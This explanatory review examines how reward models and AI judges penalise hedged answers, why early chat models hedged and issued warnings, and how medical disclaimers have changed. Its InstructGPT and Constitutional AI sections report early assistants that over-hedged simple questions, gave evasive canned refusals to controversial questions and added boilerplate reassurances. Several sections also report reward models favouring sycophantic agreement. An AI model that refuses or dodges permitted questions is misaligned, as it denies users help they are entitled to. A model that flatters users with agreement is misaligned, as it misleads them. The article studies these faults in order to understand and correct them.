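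Much of that discrepancy may come from the test. The responses were very short, and "I think it's" isn't a complete answer, so the model was scoring text unlike most of its training data. There were only about six questions per phrase, all about capital cities. The model also dates from 2023 and is weak by current standards. It scores 26.4%, close to chance, on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers.

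### The same answer with and without a hedge

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge. The models were the OpenAssistant model, one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from Skywork's Reward-V2 series, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The questions came from four benchmarks covering school maths, exam subjects, mixed reasoning tasks and factual questions with plausible wrong options.

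The plain version introduced the answer with "The answer is", and the hedged version introduced the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Their ideal ranking, from best to worst, was a plain right answer, a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer.

The table gives unweighted averages over the four benchmarks. The "after" figures come from an edit to the reward models that is explained below.

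| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain version: before | After | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 46% | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 5% | 60% | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 13% | 64% | 53% | 74% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 26% | 70% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 5% | 60% | 46% | 72% |

Before the edit, all five models on average scored a wrong answer higher when it had no hedge. This was true in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was the Allen Institute model on the factual questions, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 63% of the time.

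A 95% win rate shows that the penalty is consistent but doesn't show how large it is, since even a tiny fixed penalty would make the plain version win every pair. Comparing hedged right answers with plain wrong ones gives a better idea of its size, because the penalty must outweigh the advantage of being right to change which answer wins. Adding the hedge lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The Skywork Llama model, the best reward model on the leaderboard, preferred the right answer to the wrong one about 73% of the time when the right answer was plain and 46% when it was hedged.

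This is strong evidence that, at least for reward models, the penalty isn't only about accuracy. But a reward model might still use the hedge as a clue when it can't judge an answer. Fein and colleagues checked this by separating the questions on which the model ranked the unhedged answers correctly from those on which it didn't. For Skywork Llama, the plain version of the right answer beat the hedged version 98% of the time on the first group and 94% on the second. If the penalty depended on how well the model could judge the answer, the figures should have been much further apart.

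The hedge adds seven words, but length doesn't explain the result either. The OpenAssistant model strongly favours long answers but still scored the hedged version lower. Newer reward models tend to penalise length, but much less than they penalise the hedge. When Fein and colleagues added about 300 words to correct answers to maths problems, Skywork Llama's accuracy fell by 7.5 points, compared with 27 points for the hedge across the four benchmarks.

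The OpenAssistant model, which had a large gap in the earlier probe, had the smallest accuracy penalty here, at 9.4 points. The four newer models had penalties of 23 to 31 points. The difference is partly because the older model already chose between right and wrong answers at about chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. But it also preferred the plain version of a wrong answer less consistently than the others did. The bias against hedging hasn't weakened as reward models have improved.

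The test used only one hedge, and a fairly strong one. Participants in the reliance experiment by Zhou and colleagues trusted "I think it's" far more often, so milder phrases might be penalised less. The answers were single sentences without reasoning, and each question had one correct answer. The results also can't be attributed directly to human raters, because Skywork curated its 26 million preference pairs with the help of AI. Reward models similarly favour high stated confidence scores. *Style over Substance* (2026), in which three models reviewed rewritten versions of 504 papers, found that AI judges can also penalise hedges in otherwise matched text.

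### Removing the penalty with a linear edit

The edit changes the reward model's activations, a list of numbers $h$, at the last token of an answer. In many reward models, the final step computes the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers, $r = w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights.

Fein and colleagues ran several hundred hedged and plain versions of the same answers through each model and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations of every new answer:

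$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For a model with a weighted-sum output, the reward becomes

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

$p \cdot h$ measures how strongly the answer points in the hedging direction, and $w \cdot p$ is the change in reward per unit of $p \cdot h$. If $w \cdot p = -0.5$ and a hedge increases $p \cdot h$ by 4, the hedge lowers the reward by 2 points. The edit removes that penalty without retraining.

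The edit removed nearly all of the average loss in accuracy, reducing penalties of 9 to 31 points to differences between −3.6 and +1.8 points. After the edit, the four newer models scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 60% to 70% of the time, which is the preference Fein and colleagues wanted.

The edit also weakened a correct preference. When the newer models ranked the answers correctly, they had favoured the plain version of the right answer 95% to 99% of the time. After the edit, this fell to 63% to 72%, so they often favoured the hedged version even when they could identify the right answer.

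Still, the wording preferences became more informative. After the edit, Skywork Llama preferred the plain version of the right answer 65% of the time on questions it ranked correctly and 39% of the time on the others, a gap of 26 points, up from 4. Removing the general dislike of hedges revealed a weaker preference that depended on whether the model could judge the answer. On the maths benchmark, however, two of the Skywork models still favoured the plain version at least half the time when they had ranked the answers wrongly.

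Removing a direction could also remove useful information about quality, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the edit, and only the weak OpenAssistant model changed by more than 0.6 points. The edit also had some effect on ordinary text. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases from the benchmark where the edit changed the winning answer, and had GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty in each response from 1 to 10. The new winners averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the old ones. The difference is modest, but the edit was built from a single sentence pattern.

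Benchmark accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when their size changes. In one of the Skywork models, the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers shrank from 20.2 to 5.2. If a developer kept the same β, the KL penalty would be about four times as strong relative to the reward, and the policy would learn less about both quality and hedging, though lowering β would compensate.

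Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy with the edited reward models, so their results don't show whether such a policy would hedge more, or hedge in the right places. The edit worked much less well on agreement. It couldn't reduce the models' preference for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion without also reducing their preference for agreeing with a right one, or causing other problems. The penalty on hedging is apparently easier to isolate than the preference for agreement.

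### How a small dataset can change the reward for hedging

How a reward model scores hedges depends on its training pairs, and this can change as a side effect of training for something else. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) studied whether reward models trained to prefer harmful advice in one domain would also prefer it in others. As a control, Puri and Prakash fine-tuned a model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer marked as better. The chosen answers happened to contain 37% more hedges than the rejected ones, averaging 6.05 against 4.43.

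They then used the model to score 799 new pairs of sound and harmful advice. The correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in hedge count rose from 0.07 before the fine-tuning to 0.26 after it. Fine-tuning on only 1,000 pairs therefore made the reward model respond more favourably to hedged text, although nobody had labelled the pairs for hedging.

The hedges may not have caused the change. The chosen answers were also 29% longer, and 41% of the pairs had an exclamation mark in the politer answer only. Politeness and hedging also overlap, since "you might want to" softens an instruction without expressing much doubt. In the pair that Puri and Prakash print as an example, the rejected answer contains most of the hedges ("might", "generally", "usually"), which is the opposite of the average.

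Fine-tuning had also shrunk the average reward gap between sound and harmful answers in the evaluation pairs from 37 points to 3. Small features such as hedging could therefore account for more of the remaining variation in reward, even if the model rewarded them no more than before.

The starting correlation of 0.07 came from the same Skywork Llama model that scored plain answers above hedged ones in almost every matched pair. When two answers differ mainly in whether their advice is dangerous, a penalty for hedging barely affects the scores, so a correlation across such pairs can miss it.

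## Do AI judges penalise uncertainty when they supply the preferences?

AI judges usually mark an answer down for hedging, even when the hedge doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Weak judges do this a lot. Strong judges mostly do it less, although GPT-4o penalised hedging heavily in one test. The claim that training on these judgments teaches a model to hedge less is an inference from the mathematics of training.

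### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the simplest form of RLAIF, a developer samples two answers to a prompt, puts them in a second prompt with instructions on what to look for, and records which answer the AI judge picks. The picks then serve as preference data, as human labels would.

A developer could ask for calibrated wording in the judge's prompt, for instance by saying that doubtful claims need a hedge and established facts don't. They could also ask for it in a constitution, a document of principles that guides the judge. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues show how a constitution can feed into a reward. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, including some on overstating certainty, and used 89 of them. Each of three open models then scored candidate answers on these criteria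 and, guided by the constitution, ranked the answers. The researchers used a linear fit to find the weights that best predicted the rankings, and an answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores. They fine-tuned each model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

Fitting the weights shows what a judge rewards in practice. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive when Gemma 3 12B did the ranking, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A principle against unwarranted certainty could fail in the same way. Gaebler and colleagues could correct the sycophancy weight by hand, and they also fitted a version that prevented any criterion from having a weight of the wrong sign. A developer could do the same for overstated certainty, but the judge would still have to recognise it.

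### Marking answers against a reference

The most direct test of how judges treat hedges is EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Its first part has 2,000 items, each with a factual question, a reference answer, and an answer by GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote every answer twice, adding a strengthener in one version and a hedge in the other. The phrases came from the 20 most common of each kind in the counts by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, and the researchers sampled them according to how often models use them. They checked the rewrites by hand and edited about 2% of them. Each answer therefore exists in three versions that are all right or all wrong.

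The judge sees the question, the reference and one version of the answer, and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct. The table shows the share of GPT-4's 844 right and 156 wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
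| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Every judge accepted fewer answers when they were hedged, whether the answers were right or wrong. Llama-3-8B rejected more than half of the right hedged answers, even though it had the reference answer. Strengtheners reduced acceptance less: Llama-3-8B accepted 90.1% of right answers that contained one, and GPT-4o accepted 91.2%. The researchers conclude that larger models are more robust. This holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o lost 19 points while Llama-3-70B lost 3. GPT-4o fell less on the Bing answers, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

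The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favoured answers with markers. This appears to be a mistake in its summary table, where the values for right and wrong answers seem to be swapped in GPT-4 Turbo's row. The figures above come from the paper's separate results for its two sets of questions, which show the usual pattern.

Part of the penalty may come from the hedging phrases used. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "I don't know" made up about 15% of the hedges, and a strict marker might reasonably treat "I don't know, but it's Nouakchott" as a failure to answer. This could explain much of GPT-4o's 19-point loss, but only a small part of Llama-3-8B's 47-point loss.

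Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, so the researchers also report a verdict switch rate, the share of items on which adding markers changes the verdict in either direction:

$$\text{VSR} = \text{C2I} + \text{I2C}$$

C2I is the percentage of items on which the judge's verdict changed from correct to incorrect, and I2C is the percentage on which it changed from incorrect to correct. The change in accuracy is I2C − C2I. Llama-3-8B's switch rate on the hedged right answers was 47.4%, with 47.3% changing from correct to incorrect and 0.1% the other way.

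### Choosing between two answers

The second part of EMBER is closer to the task that produces preference data. It has 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong answer written by GPT-4o, and the judge has to pick the right one. Either answer can be plain, strengthened or hedged, which gives nine versions of each pair. For example, when the instruction asks for the first prime number above 50, the judge may have to choose between a hedged 53 and a confident 51. The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour an answer because of its position.

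| Judge | Both plain | Only the right answer hedged | Only the wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% |

The figures are the share of pairs in which the judge picked the right answer. GPT-4o was the steadiest judge here despite doing badly when marking against a reference, so doing well on one task doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. Adding a strengthener to the right answer also made every judge less likely to pick it, though adding a hedge had a larger effect. The judges therefore ranked plain wording first, strengtheners second and hedges last, the same order as the human choices in public preference data.

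When both answers were hedged, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but its switch rate, the share of verdicts that changed, was 22.1%. The switch rate is useful here because 12.0% of verdicts went from wrong to right and 10.1% from right to wrong, so the changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure.

In all these pairs, one answer is right and the other is wrong. Preference data often contain pairs whose answers are closer in quality, and hedging had more influence on these. The researchers compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both answers, one or neither might be right. Llama-3-70B preferred the stronger model 58.6% of the time when neither side hedged. When the stronger model's answers contained hedges, this fell to 22.8%, so over a third of the preferences moved to the weaker model. The same judge had lost 16.5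 points when the hedge was on the only right answer in the pair.

### Why the human judges weren't swayed

The researchers also gave 100 of the question-answering items to nine people, with three people marking each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on strengthened ones and 87.0% on hedged ones, a difference of one verdict out of 300. GPT-4o's accuracy on the full set fell from about 90% to 80% when the answers were hedged. The human test was small enough to miss a bias of four or five points, but it would probably have detected one of ten. People agreed with each other somewhat less about hedged answers, with an average kappa (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for plain answers, though different people marked each version.

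This need not conflict with the public preference data, in which raters choose hedged answers less often, because the tasks are different. Here the person has a reference answer. For one item, which asks who wrote a particular song, the reference is Neil Young, so the person only has to check whether the answer names him, and a hedge doesn't affect that. Someone choosing the better of two answers usually has no reference, and may take a hedge as a sign of error or prefer the answer that reads better.

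This explanation doesn't cover the AI judges, which also had the reference and still rejected correct answers. So there is fairly good evidence that AI judges are more biased than people when marking answers. There is no such evidence for choosing between answers, because the researchers didn't give the pairs to people. They were concerned that the instructions call for knowledge that varies from person to person. Comparing the pairwise figures above with the rates in public preference data doesn't settle this either, since the answers and hedges are different.

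### Judges from 2025

Newer judges resist confident wording better, at least when the two answers differ clearly in quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used the benchmark JudgeBiasBench to test 18 judges for 12 kinds of bias. For assertiveness, they took pairs of answers that people had ranked and had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive. They kept the 351 of 500 pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human ranking. They then measured the share of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewriting.

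That share was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini, 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The four models that developers had fine-tuned as judges did worse than most general models, at 26% to 68%, and Prometheus 7B was the worst of all. The seven reward models ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%.

The low figures may understate the penalty for hedging. The filter removed any pair on which the rewriting had swayed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these may be the pairs most likely to sway other strong judges. The rewriting also changed both answers. EMBER's judges penalised strengtheners too, so adding "undoubtedly" to the worse answer may have partly offset the effect of toning down the better one.

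The result for Skywork's Llama 8B reward model, the one with the 6.3% share, depends heavily on the test. Fein and colleagues found that it nearly always scored a plain answer above a hedged copy of the same answer. In JudgeBiasBench, the original difference in quality between the answers was usually enough to outweigh such a preference.

Some of the flips may also be noise. Over all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from a right verdict to a wrong one 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. If the rewriting had pulled verdicts only towards the worse answer, there should have been far fewer flips from wrong to right. The pull was much clearer for Prometheus, which went from right to wrong 1,251 times and from wrong to right 352 times.

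Judges also penalise hedging when they score answers instead of picking winners, and when the hedges are softer. For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues prepared a confident and a hedged answer to each of 100 job-interview questions, with the same content in both. They chose hedges such as "I think" and "it seems" to avoid suggesting that the candidate lacked knowledge. Seven language models scored the answers on a five-point rubric, and all of them scored the hedged answers lower. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28. Some of this gap may be specific to interviews, where an employer might value a confident manner in itself.

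The judges' explanations didn't always identify hedging as the problem. Kharchenko and colleagues read 132 of the models' final hiring rationales and found complaints about missing detail in 60 of the 66 about hedged interviews and 53 of the 66 about confident ones, although both versions contained the same information. A developer who read only the explanations could conclude that the judge was rewarding detail.

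### Do reasoning and warnings help?

The EMBER judges had to answer without explaining themselves, so reasoning first might have helped them look past the wording. The researchers tested this with Llama-3-70B. Separately, they added a sentence to the prompt warning the judge that the markers might be misleading.

| Prompt | Right answers accepted, plain → hedged | Right answer picked, both plain → only right one hedged |
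|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| With a warning | 93.6% → 89.3% | 88.3% → 74.1% |
| With reasoning | 93.6% → 80.0% | 94.8% → 87.1% |

The paper concludes that both changes make judges more robust but do not solve the problem. This holds for the pairs, where reasoning cut the loss from 16.5 points to 7.7. But when the judge marked right answers against a reference, reasoning increased the loss from 3.0 points to 13.6. This may be because a judge that has to write out its reasons is more likely to comment on the hedge and then treat that comment as a reason to reject the answer.

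*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) also found that the effect of assertive wording on verdicts depends on the prompting method, and that more elaborate reasoning can increase it. When one of two candidates was made more assertive, a baseline prompt shifted the probability of the verdict towards that candidate by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the judge, and 48% to 67% of the explanations followed the assertive wording. The shifts were 0.08 to 0.14 with a second prompting method, SCoT, and 0.02 or less with a third, PBP.

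Even a judge that ignored hedges completely would not train the policy to hedge only its wrong answers. EMBER counts any change of verdict as a fault, which is the right standard for marking, and the warning in its prompt doesn't instruct the judge to favour hedges on wrong answers.

### From a biased judge to a blunter policy

A judge can look robust on a benchmark and still penalise hedges enough to matter in training. GPT-4o's odds of picking the right answer were 13.9 to 1 when both answers were plain and 7.5 to 1 when the right one was hedged. Under the usual preference formula, the hedge therefore lowered the reward by about 0.6 points. Hedging the wrong answer instead raised the odds to 25 to 1, which also implies a penalty of about 0.6 points. For Llama-3-70B, the same calculation gives a penalty of about 1.1 points when the right answer is hedged, and about 1.6 in the comparison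 of the stronger and weaker models.

With β = 0.25, a gap of −0.6 would reduce the share of hedged answers from 30% to under 4%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the judge penalises every hedge equally, whatever the answer. EMBER's hedges are mostly blunt phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the judge might penalise milder ones less. The estimate also assumes that the reward model, or DPO, learns the judge's preference accurately.

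Two training experiments support parts of this inference, but neither measured hedging. Gaebler and colleagues traced sycophancy from the judge's rankings to trained models. As they increased the penalty on sycophancy, the models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text not used in training. Changing a reward derived from AI rankings therefore changed the policy's behaviour. However, they trained only on the best of a fixed set of answers, which optimises less strongly than having the policy generate new answers and training it to increase their reward.

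Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edited the final layer of existing reward models to make them depend less on features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. They found that this raised accuracy on JudgeBiasBench by an average of 6.9 points across five reward models. They then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train two small policies, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model with and without the edits, and had Claude Sonnet 5 assess the results. Training with the edited reward model led to less padding and less sycophancy, with answers of similar quality. The policies' answers were scored only for quality, verbosity and sycophancy, so the study doesn't show whether the edits changed how confident they sounded.

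## Why did early chat models hedge and warn so much, and have the warnings since declined?

Early chat models hedged and warned so much partly because their training rewarded caution. OpenAI told its raters to value humility, and Anthropic's raters preferred replies that dodged sensitive questions. Since then, warnings that the model is not a doctor have become rare in most models, but advice to see a professional is still very common. The published evidence doesn't show how much of the decline developers intended.

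### InstructGPT and the pumpkin

OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training GPT-3 with SFT, a reward model and PPO, using labels from about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that the model could "overly hedge". When asked a simple question, it sometimes said there was no single answer and listed several, even when the context made one of them fairly clear.

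In their example, the 175-billion-parameter model was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that there was no way to predict this accurately because of the many factors involved, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density, the pumpkin's material, the force of the impact and the distance between the two. It then offered some likely outcomes, ranging from a cracked pumpkin to a completely obliterated one. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode, so the model put the best answer last.

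The researchers had instructed labellers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected that labellers therefore tended to favour hedged outputs and that the reward model learned this preference. If so, this is the amplification described earlier, but in the opposite direction. Suppose the instruction led labellers to choose the hedged answer 60% of the time. The reward gap would be +0.4, and at β = 0.1 the hedged share could rise from 30% to 96%. This preference would also explain hedging on easy questions, because a labeller who rewards humility regardless of the question creates the same gap for a question about pumpkins as for one about an unsolved problem in physics.

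This is a plausible guess by people who knew the data, but they didn't test it. They noticed the habit while using the model, didn't measure how often it occurred, and picked the pumpkin prompt because it showed the fault. The only other answer they printed was GPT-3's, in which the pumpkin is a strong magnet and the cannonball bounces off. The SFT model's answer would have been a more useful comparison, since the hedging could have come from the example answers that labellers wrote. Labellers might also have liked the long list of factors because it looked thorough.

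OpenAI did not want hedging everywhere. In its instructions for the final evaluations, it told labellers that a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should correct the false premise, not answer "It's not totally clear." Those instructions may not have shaped the reward model, though, because labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training and put the other two first only in the final evaluations.

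InstructGPT's over-hedging is compatible with the public preference data, in which hedged answers lost slightly more often than unhedged ones. Those datasets didn't include InstructGPT's comparisons, and raters given different instructions can produce rewards that favor hedging in one case and penalize it in another.

### Harmlessness training and evasive answers

Training against harmful answers also made early chat models more cautious. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier assistant that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be both helpful and harmless. The assistant often refused controversial questions and gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable question, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

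Anthropic's researchers traced the model's evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded it. The workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and compared pairs of replies on harm alone. An evasive reply does no harm, so it beats any answer that takes a risk. Anthropic collected the helpfulness comparisons separately, so the harmlessness data did not penalize useless replies. Evasive replies to sensitive prompts therefore earned more reward than non-evasive ones.

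The same arrangement probably encourages disclaimers. A warning can make an answer look safer and seldom makes it look more harmful, so a rater who judges only harm has little reason to mark it down. If the model learns to add warnings as a general habit, it will also add them when answering harmless questions. This explanation of disclaimers is an inference, because Bai and colleagues described evasive replies but didn't count phrases such as "as an AI language model".

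They also suspected that the assistant grew more evasive during training. In later tests, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, and the assistant's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages of RLHF. Growing evasiveness would explain the fall, but the evidence is indirect. The rating of a model trained only for helpfulness also fell, which they attributed to a growing willingness to help with dangerous requests.

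Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to remove the evasiveness without making the model more harmful. A model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticised its own answer according to a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, then trained it further with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In this stage, an AI judge compared each pair of answers using one of 16 principles, while people still labelled helpfulness. Bai and colleagues describe the resulting model as "virtually never evasive", and support this with sample replies rather than a measured rate of evasive answers.

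Too much training on the new reward made the model overly harsh or led it to add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and reduced the judge's certainty. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its preferences were close to 0% or 100%, and restricting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results. A 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4, so the restriction left a much smaller gap for training to amplify.

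### Vague answers that contain no hedge

The pumpkin answer overstates the uncertainty and covers so many possibilities that it could hardly be wrong. An answer can have the second fault without using any hedging phrase. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls this vagueness, and defines it as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise would be that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague answer would be that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

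If a user asks for the capital of Mauritania, a hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" gives them a name and a warning to check it. "Mauritania's capital is an important administrative centre" sounds confident but doesn't answer the question.

Vague answers are also safer when a rater is looking for errors. An answer with three independent specific claims, each 80% likely to be right, has a 51% chance of containing no error, compared with 97% if the claims are vague and each 99% likely to be right. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the bias towards vagueness may arise because raters penalise vague statements less, as they are harder to prove false.

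One test of whether reward models favor vague answers used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a good answer needs detail. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it concrete again. The reward models compared these two rewrites, so GPT-4o's style alone couldn't explain their preference. Four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset than the models in the hedging test described above, preferred the vague version about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

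With only 100 questions, 61% is a modest preference. The disagreement with people is better evidence of a fault, but the people in this part of the study were three of the paper's authors, because the questions needed expertise. They knew what the study was about, although they agreed with each other fairly well (86%).

Retraining reduced the reward models' bias toward vague answers. The researchers took preference pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of these pairs. The bias fell by about 30 percentage points, and the models' disagreement with people fell by 23 points, with a wide margin of error (9 to 36). Scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed.

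Reward models therefore tend to give lower scores to "I'm not sure" and, in this test, higher scores to answers that make few definite claims. A model trained on these scores could hedge less while also telling the reader less, and a count of hedging phrases would show only that it had become more confident.

### Medical disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) made the best-known count of disclaimers over time in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 medical questions that patients search for online, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025 they ran each question three times on 17 language models released from 2022 onwards. They also tested models that accept images on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, with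 questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

They searched the answers for phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and also reviewed the answers by hand. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, because it is not a statement about the model's own limits.

On average, models from 2022 included a disclaimer in 26.3% of their answers to the written questions. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The rate fell at each of four developers. The fifth, DeepSeek, had only models from 2024 in the sample.

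| Developer | Earlier models | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7% | GPT-4.5 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta 6% | Grok 3 0% |

The yearly averages look smoother than the data behind them. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and the 2024 figure depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash. If all nine models from 2024 have equal weight, as the models from 2023 and 2025 do, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. Outside Google, most of the fall had therefore happened by 2024. Sharma and colleagues fitted a straight line to the four averages and estimated a drop of 8.1 points a year, but that line falls below zero in 2025.

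The years are when each model was released, but all the answers date from early 2025. Developers can update a model without changing its name, so the GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study may not behave like the one people used in 2022.

For medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the paper's own rates for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. The average across the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the rate roughly halved.

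More accurate models included fewer disclaimers in answers about images (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues consider this dangerous because users may trust the answers too much. They want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. The correlation doesn't show that accuracy caused the decline, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

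It is also unclear how useful the old disclaimers were. Models included them more often with high-risk images. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, added one to its answers for 52% of the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, compared with 34% of mammograms overall. But averaged across all the models, 12.6% of answers about mental health had disclaimers, compared with only 2.5% of answers about medication and drug interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous.

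### A 2026 audit of mental-health advice

More recent models don't all follow the same trend. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on 19 mental-health cases. They wrote each case in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient, followed it with one of five requests for recommendations, and ran every prompt three times, which gave 35,055 answers. An AI judge checked each answer for a disclaimer and for a recommendation to see a professional.

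Overall, 11% of answers had a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. The rate was below 2% in 21 of the 41 models and 91% in Qwen 3.5 Plus. Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across model families or generations. The table shows selected rates for the patient's version of the cases, from older to newer models.

| Developer | Answers to patients with a disclaimer |
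|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 12%, GPT-4.1 5%, GPT-5 0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 62%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 2%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 56%, Grok 4.5 50%, Grok 4.6 40% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 8B 8%, Qwen 3.5 Plus 91%, Qwen 3.7 Plus 51%, Qwen 3.8 Max 4% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 27%, Kimi K3 1% |
| Anthropic | nine Claude models, 0% to 5% |

Several model families show a decline, but their starting points are surprising. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, yet the later Grok 4.3 included them in more than half of its answers to patients. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave almost none on written questions, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro included them in most answers. Either these developers' models became more cautious again after early 2025, or the two studies measured different things.

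Both studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the results suggest that the measurement matters a lot. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health. In the 2026 audit the figure was 12% for patients, 24% for caregivers and 4% for clinicians. The questions and detection methods changed between the studies, and the model may have changed too. The gap between the two studies' figures is larger than the whole decline in the earlier study's yearly averages, so the studies can't be combined into one trend.

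The 2026 audit gave all models the same prompts, and other kinds of warning were far more common than the disclaimer that the model is not a doctor. The AI judge found a recommendation to see a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers and 66% of answers to clinicians. The judge overcounted somewhat, marking this advice in 85% of answers in a validation sample, compared with 74% for human coders. Even so, a model that rarely gives the disclaimer may still advise most people to see a professional.

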